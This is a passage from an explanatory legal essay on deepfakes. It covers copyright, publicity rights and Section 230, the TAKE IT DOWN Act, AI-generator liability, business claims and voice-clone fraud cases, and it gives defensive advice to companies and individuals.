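Fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, is another obstacle. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. *Deepfakes Deep Trouble* (2020), a post on a Cardozo law journal's website, predicts that copyright claims over deepfakes will probably fail because the makers transform their sources and often earn nothing.

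That prediction now looks too confident. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that adding new expression is not enough to make a use fair when the new work serves much the same commercial purpose as the original. A face-swapped sexual video may compete with the film it copies, so the studio has a strong argument against fair use. The woman whose selfie supplied the face has a harder case, because the video does not reduce any market for the selfie. In the Ninth Circuit, she must also consider fair use before sending a takedown notice, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages.

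### Whether the right of publicity escapes Section 230

The right of publicity belongs to the person depicted, regardless of who took the photograph. Victims could use it against platforms if it counted as intellectual property. Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", but Congress did not define the phrase, and courts disagree on whether it includes state law.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property law. The court reasoned that because state laws differ and a website is visible in every state, letting each state decide what counts as intellectual property would undermine Congress's aim of shielding the internet from differing state rules. The right of publicity is state law, so platforms are immune from claims under it in the Ninth Circuit, which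 includes California.

The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television news anchor in Philadelphia, had found a security-camera photograph of herself in a Facebook advertisement for a dating service. The court found that the word "any" did not exclude state law, and it treated Pennsylvania's right of publicity as a property right in the commercial value of a person's identity. Hepp and Facebook's parent company settled in 2023, before any court decided whether the company was liable.

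Goodyear reports that federal trial courts in New Hampshire, Ohio and Florida have also allowed state publicity claims under the exception. A judge in New York sided with the platforms in 2023 for a different reason, ruling that New York's statute is a privacy law because it protects the person and not their property. A victim's chances against a platform therefore depend partly on which court hears the case and how the state describes the right.

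Goodyear, a professor at New York Law School, argues that courts should treat the right of publicity as intellectual property. Doing so could make platforms liable for users' deepfakes without any action by Congress. Courts already tend to describe the right that way. Of the 237 decisions he found that mention the two terms close together, 217 date from 2000 or later.

Goodyear would have courts borrow a rule from trademark law. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that an online marketplace is responsible for counterfeit goods only if it knows of particular listings and fails to remove them. Under the same rule, a platform would have to remove a deepfake after the person depicted reported it, unless the First Amendment protected the video. He would also let courts require platforms to block exact copies of a deepfake they had already removed.

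This would do little for victims of sexual deepfakes in states where the right covers only commercial uses, so Goodyear also wants courts to drop that limit and return to the right's original purpose of protecting dignity. The right emerged in the 1890s, when portable cameras and mass-market newspapers first made it easy to spread pictures of people without their consent.

The two halves of the proposal are in tension. The right of publicity falls outside Section 230 immunity because courts see it as property with commercial value, as in *Hepp*. The more a court treats the right as protecting dignity, the more it resembles the privacy law that the New York judge left within that immunity. Goodyear accepts that the proposal depends on disputed readings of the law, and few courts have decided whether a platform is liable for its users' violations of the right.

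The proposed NO FAKES Act would settle part of the dispute. According to American Action Forum's *The Pros and Cons of the NO FAKES Act*, the bill would make the right over digital replicas federal intellectual property, which falls outside Section 230 even on the Ninth Circuit's reading, and could make platforms liable for hosting deepfakes.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress addressed sexual deepfakes more directly in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), this requirement applies broadly to websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, and covers duplicates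 of the images.

The Act avoids the main weakness of a copyright notice because a victim does not have to own the photograph. She also does not have to prove a tort or find the person who posted it. Section 230 would have prevented states from imposing this duty on platforms, but Congress can limit an immunity that it created.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty, and a platform that breaks it risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. A victim whose request is ignored cannot sue under the Act, but she can complain through a website that the FTC opened on the first day of enforcement (FTC, 2026). The agency has also sent warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). The FTC's guidance for businesses, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests that platforms number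 each request and keep victims informed of its progress.

Critics think the Act makes removal too easy. The poster has no statutory right to send a counter-notice, and the removal rules have no exception for parody or matters of public concern. Goodyear thinks the removal duty is probably unconstitutional for these reasons, and expects the 48-hour deadline to push platforms toward automatic deletion. Greeno (2025), in *The Legal Fallout of New Online Takedown Powers*, agrees that the exceptions are too narrow and argues that the Act conflicts with the purposes of Section 230. The court in *Zeran* worried about a similar danger, but because the Act covers only intimate images, people have less room to use it to suppress ordinary criticism.

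Because of the same limit, the Act does not cover the chief executive's clip. In December 2025, two House members introduced a bill, the Deepfake Liability Act, that would make Section 230 immunity conditional on a "duty of care". Platforms would have to take basic steps to prevent cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes, and respond to victims' reports, according to Deseret News' *Reps. Maloy and Auchincloss introduce Deepfake Liability Act* (2025).

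### Companies whose AI tools make the image

A host is immune under Section 230 because someone else provided the deepfake, so a company whose own tool generated the image has a weaker claim to immunity. The user may supply a photograph and a line of instructions, but the tool produces the naked body, so the company seems at least partly responsible for creating the image. Section 230 may not apply if a court considers AI output the company's own product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*.

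An AI company can reply that its tool merely carries out the user's instructions, and point out that Section 230 protects providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI goes beyond those functions when it generates poetry or polemics. The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230, so his remark is not binding.

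*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) rejects blanket immunity for AI and concludes that immunity depends on the technical details of each system. For instance, a chatbot that copies a sentence from someone's website has a better claim to immunity than an image generator that invents a scene. In late 2025, courts were still deciding whether the immunity covers AI-generated speech, according to The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025).

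Even without Section 230 immunity, a victim would have to prove a tort to hold a company liable. Defamation requires fault, which is hard to show when no employee knew about the image. A negligent design claim may suit such cases better because it concerns the company's own decisions, such as whether to block requests to undress real people. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a negligent design claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving.

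## Fraud, lost business and the advice to companies and individuals

A company cannot sue for invasion of privacy or emotional distress, so if the forged clip of the chief executive drives customers away, the executive's employer needs other claims. Ferraro and colleagues name several for financial harm: trade libel, interference with prospective economic advantage, unfair and deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and trademark infringement. They describe fraud at length as a risk but do not list it as a claim.

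### Trade libel and interference with business

Trade libel is a false statement that disparages a company's goods or services. The hypothetical video of a self-driving car in a fiery crash fits this definition well, but the executive's clip does not, because it isn't about anything the company sells. According to an interview on digital disinformation from the advisory firm Brunswick Group, trade libel is broader than defamation because the falsehood need not harm the company's reputation.

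Trade libel is also harder to prove than defamation. The carmaker must usually show that whoever posted the video acted with actual malice, and that the video caused a specific financial loss. Courts presume damage in many defamation cases, but in trade libel they may expect the company to name buyers who cancelled or to rule out other reasons for a fall in sales. The company cannot easily count people who see the video and choose another car without telling it.

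A claim for interference with prospective economic advantage requires that the defendant knew about and deliberately disrupted a likely business relationship between the victim and someone else. Many states also require the defendant to have used wrongful means, such as fraud or defamation. The Brunswick Group interview gives the example of the fake Starbucks promotion, which aimed to damage the chain's business with its customers. But in *Westside Center Associates v. Safeway* (1996), a California appeals court rejected a claim based on harm to a business's whole market, because the business could not point to particular relationships. Starbucks would have the same difficulty. A company that lost a nearly signed contract after the other side saw a deepfake would have a much stronger case.

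The First Amendment limits both claims. In *Blatty v. New York Times* (1986), the California Supreme Court applied the constitutional limits on defamation to every claim based on an injurious falsehood. A company that would lose a defamation case over a parody therefore gains nothing by suing for trade libel instead.

### Unfair practices and unjust enrichment

State laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices mainly regulate how businesses sell things. Some let only consumers sue, while others also let businesses sue. The FTC enforces the federal equivalent, which gives victims no right to sue. A rival carmaker that used the fake crash video to promote its own cars would be an obvious defendant under many state laws, but they might not cover a prankster who sells nothing.

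The law is less clear when someone lies to attract an audience and then sells that audience something unrelated. Ferraro, Hogue and Tompros describe Smartmatic's suit against Michael Lindell, head of the bedding company MyPillow, who followed his claims of election fraud with promotional codes for his products. A federal judge let that case go ahead in 2022. But in December 2024 a Connecticut appeals court ruled that the Sandy Hook families had no valid claim under the state's unfair trade practices law against Alex Jones, who had sold products to the audience for his lies. The court removed $150 million from the families' award but left most of it in place because it rested on other claims.

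Unjust enrichment requires a defendant to give up a benefit gained unfairly at the plaintiff's expense. The Brunswick Group interview suggests using it against short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) who spread false stories about a company. But their profits come from other investors. In October 2018, for instance, a forged Defense Department memo lowered the share prices of Broadcom and CA Technologies, which Broadcom had agreed to buy. Even if the forger had bet against the shares, the profit would not have come from either company. The claim works better against a swindler who holds the victim's own money, although some states do not recognise it as a separate claim.

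### Trademarks and false endorsement

The Lanham Act prohibits using a company's trademark without consent to sell or advertise goods or services in a way likely to confuse people. Registration makes ownership easier to prove, but the Act also protects unregistered marks. According to the Brunswick Group interview, a company could use trademark law against anyone who puts its logo on a fake news item to make the item look genuine.

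That is probably too broad, because confusion alone is not enough. In *Bosley Medical v. Kremer* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that a dissatisfied customer did not infringe a hair-restoration company's trademark by using its name as the address of a critical website, since he was not selling anything there. The Fourth Circuit took a wider view in *PETA v. Doughney* (2001), ruling against a man who put a parody called "People Eating Tasty Animals" at peta.org, partly because the site could stop people from reaching the animal rights group's own services. The Starbucks hoaxer sold nothing either, but the fake advertisement promoted Starbucks drinks, so the result might depend on the court.

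The Act also covers false endorsement, which means using someone's identity to falsely suggest that they support a product. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the singer Tom Waits sued Frito-Lay for hiring another singer to imitate his gravelly voice in a radio advertisement for Doritos. The Ninth Circuit agreed that he had a false endorsement claim. An advertisement that used a cloned voice would raise the same issue.

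This claim mostly helps people whose voice or face consumers already recognise, which may explain why Ferraro and Tompros considered remedies for celebrities separately. Like the right of publicity, it would do little for the chief executive, because the forged clip is not used to sell anything. But if a rival carmaker used the fake crash in its advertising, the manufacturer could sue under another part of the Act, which lets businesses recover losses from a competitor's false advertising.

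### Who can sue for fraud

To win a civil fraud case, a victim must prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement about something important, intending the victim to rely on it, and that the victim reasonably relied on it and lost money. The claim therefore belongs to the person who believed the deepfake. A company has a fraud claim if its finance director sends money after a call in a cloned voice, but not merely because its customers believed a forged clip of its chief executive.

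The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money by deception through phone calls or electronic messages that cross state or national borders. It carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years, but only federal prosecutors can enforce it. If they win a conviction, the court can order the defendant to repay the victim.

Victims can use the wire fraud statute indirectly through the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which lets them sue for three times their loss. They must show a pattern of crimes, so a single fraudulent call is not enough. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court limited these private suits to injuries suffered in the United States.

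Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5 prohibit deception in connection with buying or selling securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can sue for penalties, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Investors can also sue, but *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) limits this right to those who bought or sold, such as someone who sold in a panic after watching a deepfake. Shareholders who kept their shares have no claim under the rule, and neither does the company whose price fell, unless it was trading its own shares.

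### False tweets about two companies

Ferraro and colleagues mention James Alan Craig, a Scottish trader whom the SEC charged in 2015 over false tweets. According to the SEC (2015), Craig opened Twitter accounts that imitated those of two well-known securities research firms and used their logos. On January 29, 2013, he tweeted that the technology company Audience was under investigation. Its shares fell 28 percent before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. The next day he made the same false claim about Sarepta Therapeutics, whose shares fell 16 percent. Both prices recovered once the market learned of the hoax. Craig later tweeted under aliases that the SEC would struggle to identify the person responsible.

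The SEC did find him. He had made only $97 because he traded too late. Craig settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig* (2019). More than six years after the tweets, the court prohibited further violations and ordered him to pay $217, including interest. Prosecutors had also filed criminal charges.

Investors who sold at the bottom had a possible claim under Rule 10b-5, but little reason to pursue Craig in Scotland. Audience and Sarepta could have considered suing for defamation, but their share prices recovered quickly, so lasting harm would have been hard to prove. The research firms had a trademark argument because Craig copied their logos. Craig used no AI, but the same parties could have sued him if he had used a convincing fake video.

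### The call to the energy firm

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). After he sent it, the money went on to Mexico and then elsewhere, and the fraudsters phoned again to ask for another payment, as Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company* recounts.

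The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the fraudsters used AI. Ferraro and colleagues add in a footnote that no third party verified this, so the voice may have been a good human imitation. The uncertainty weakens the case as evidence of what voice cloning could do in 2019, but it doesn't affect a fraud claim, because the caller lied about who he was either way.

English law would probably govern most of the firm's claims, since the firm was based in Britain and acted on the call there. It could sue the callers for deceit, the English equivalent of civil fraud. It could also sue the holder of the Hungarian account for unjust enrichment, because the firm had paid by mistake. English courts will hear a case against "persons unknown", and in *CMOC v Persons Unknown* a court issued a worldwide order freezing the assets of unidentified email fraudsters. But following money through several countries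 requires lawyers in each, and their fees could soon use up much of the $243,000.

The bank that sent the payment is easier to find, but the firm would have a weak claim against it. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally has no duty to question a payment that its customer has clearly authorised, even if a fraudster has deceived the customer. Britain has since required banks to reimburse many victims of such fraud, but the scheme covers only domestic payments and excludes larger businesses.

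The firm contacted the police, who had not named any suspects when the Daily Herald reported on the case. Its insurer, Euler Hermes, said it was covering the full claim, so the firm got its money back without having to find the fraudsters. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the right to sue, so Euler Hermes would have had to decide whether a lawsuit was worthwhile.

### Losses and frozen payments

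The closest official figure for deepfake fraud in the United States comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025, people and businesses filed 22,364 complaints involving AI and reported $893 million in losses. These complaints cover much more than deepfakes, including scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses. The FBI classes frauds like the one on the energy firm as business email compromise, even when they involve a cloned voice. AI-related cases of this kind accounted for about $30 million, or 1 percent of all reported losses from business email compromise. The true figures may be higher because many victims do not realise that a scammer used AI.

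Victims have a better chance of recovering their money by acting quickly than by suing. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases, and they froze $679 million, or 58 percent of the amount at risk. The rate was 61 percent for money sent to American accounts and about 52 percent for money sent abroad. The FBI asked only when it thought a freeze was worth trying, so these rates are a poor guide to the average victim's chances, and freezing money does not guarantee its return.

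A request to freeze an account over one fraud can also protect later victims. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to fraudsters. A month earlier, the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze the same account over another fraud, so the bank questioned the transfer and the city's bank recalled it. In its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the FBI tells victims to ask their own bank for a recall as soon as they discover the fraud, and then to file a complaint with IC3 that includes the account details.

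### Seven practices for companies

Ferraro's June 2019 article for CNN, *Disinformation is harming businesses. Here are 6 ways to fight it*, gave companies six steps. The March 2020 paper cites the article and expands the list to seven. It addresses only companies, but individuals can adapt most of the steps.

| Practice | Reason in the March 2020 paper | What a private person can do |
|---|---|---|
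| Monitor social media | It gives early warning of a false story | Set alerts for their name and search for copies of their photos |
| Assess weaknesses | It shows which events, parts of the business and messages an attacker might exploit | Check which photos and recordings strangers can see |
| Register trademarks | Federal law protects them strongly, so a company should register before anyone misuses them | Usually nothing, unless they sell goods or services under their name |
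| Prepare and drill | A company that starts planning during an attack will respond badly | Agree on a code word with family and keep original photos |
| Contact platforms | The post may break the platform's rules, so the platform can remove it | Report the post, or send a copyright or TAKE IT DOWN Act request |
| Communicate | Customers, the press and regulators can hear the company's side directly | Tell family, friends and an employer that the material is fake |
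| Sue if necessary | Free speech protects opinion, but companies have remedies for defamation and market manipulation | Sue on the same basis, if they can afford it |

The fourth recommended practice includes giving each member of a response team a role and considering technology that makes videos of executives harder to manipulate. The sixth includes lining up outsiders who will vouch for the company. After the false reviews, the Pittsburgh pediatric practice similarly built what it called a "virtual cavalry" of people ready to speak up for vaccines. Starbucks replied directly to people who were sharing the hoax. A general announcement may introduce the rumour to customers who had never heard it, and direct replies reduce that risk.

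The practices are better suited to lies about a company than to theft from one, and none would necessarily have stopped the payment to Hungary. The paper points out elsewhere that companies traditionally check a suspicious email by phoning the supposed sender, and that realistic fakes make such checks less reliable. A stronger rule would have required the British executive to hang up and call his boss on a number he already had, or to get a second person's approval. The paper also warns that cybersecurity insurance has not usually covered damage from disinformation. Even a company whose insurance covered a payment fraud, as the energy firm's did, might therefore get nothing from its cybersecurity policy if someone circulated a fake video of its product.

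The law firm Wiley Rein gives similar advice in the more recent *Is This Real?* (2026), recommending that companies monitor for impersonation and have procedures for responding to it. It also advises them to check their own AI-generated marketing, since a company that copies someone's voice or face may itself be sued.

### When a lawsuit is worth bringing

The Brunswick Group interview gives companies three tests for deciding whether to sue: whether the person behind the hoax lives in the United States or has enough connection with it for an American court to hear the case, whether that person could pay a judgment, and whether the case is worth the time and money. Dominion's case against Fox News passed all three because the defendant was a wealthy American broadcaster and the alleged losses were enormous. A suit against the people who called the energy firm would fail the second test even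 if the firm found them, unless they still had the money. The first test can be easier to meet than the second, as in the case of Craig, who was abroad but had targeted American shares.

A plaintiff may also have to pay the other side's legal fees. Many states have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (anti-SLAPP laws), which let a defendant ask a court to dismiss a weak case over speech at an early stage. In California, a plaintiff who loses such a motion must generally pay the defendant's fees. Ferraro, Hogue and Tompros note that anti-SLAPP laws do not protect a defendant when the claim has a substantial legal basis.

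A company may still have reasons to sue someone who cannot pay damages. A lawsuit can deter others, uncover who was behind a campaign, and establish publicly that a story was false. These benefits matter more to a company with a brand to protect than to a private person, who may not want a court case to draw attention to a humiliating video.

### Advice for individuals

The March 2020 paper gives individuals no separate practical advice, but it includes a story useful to them. In February 2020 a Pennsylvania lawyer got a call from what sounded like his son, crying and asking for $9,000 in bail money. He was about to wire the money when his real son phoned to warn him. The lawyer believed the voice on the first call was an AI clone.

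The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) offers more direct help. It recommends agreeing on a secret word with family members, and hanging up on a caller who claims to be from a bank or other organisation, then looking up the organisation's number and calling back. Both precautions work however realistic the voice is. The FBI also suggests looking for distorted hands, odd shadows and unnatural movements, but this advice is becoming less useful as forgeries improve. The FBI's 2025 annual report says synthetic content is increasingly difficult to detect.

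Limiting who can see photos and recordings online gives a forger less material, but people who speak publicly for work can do little about this. Someone who has already lost money should call their bank before a lawyer, and go to the IC3 website directly instead of following a link. The FBI has warned that scammers pose as its staff, using AI-generated videos and copies of official websites, to defraud past victims again.
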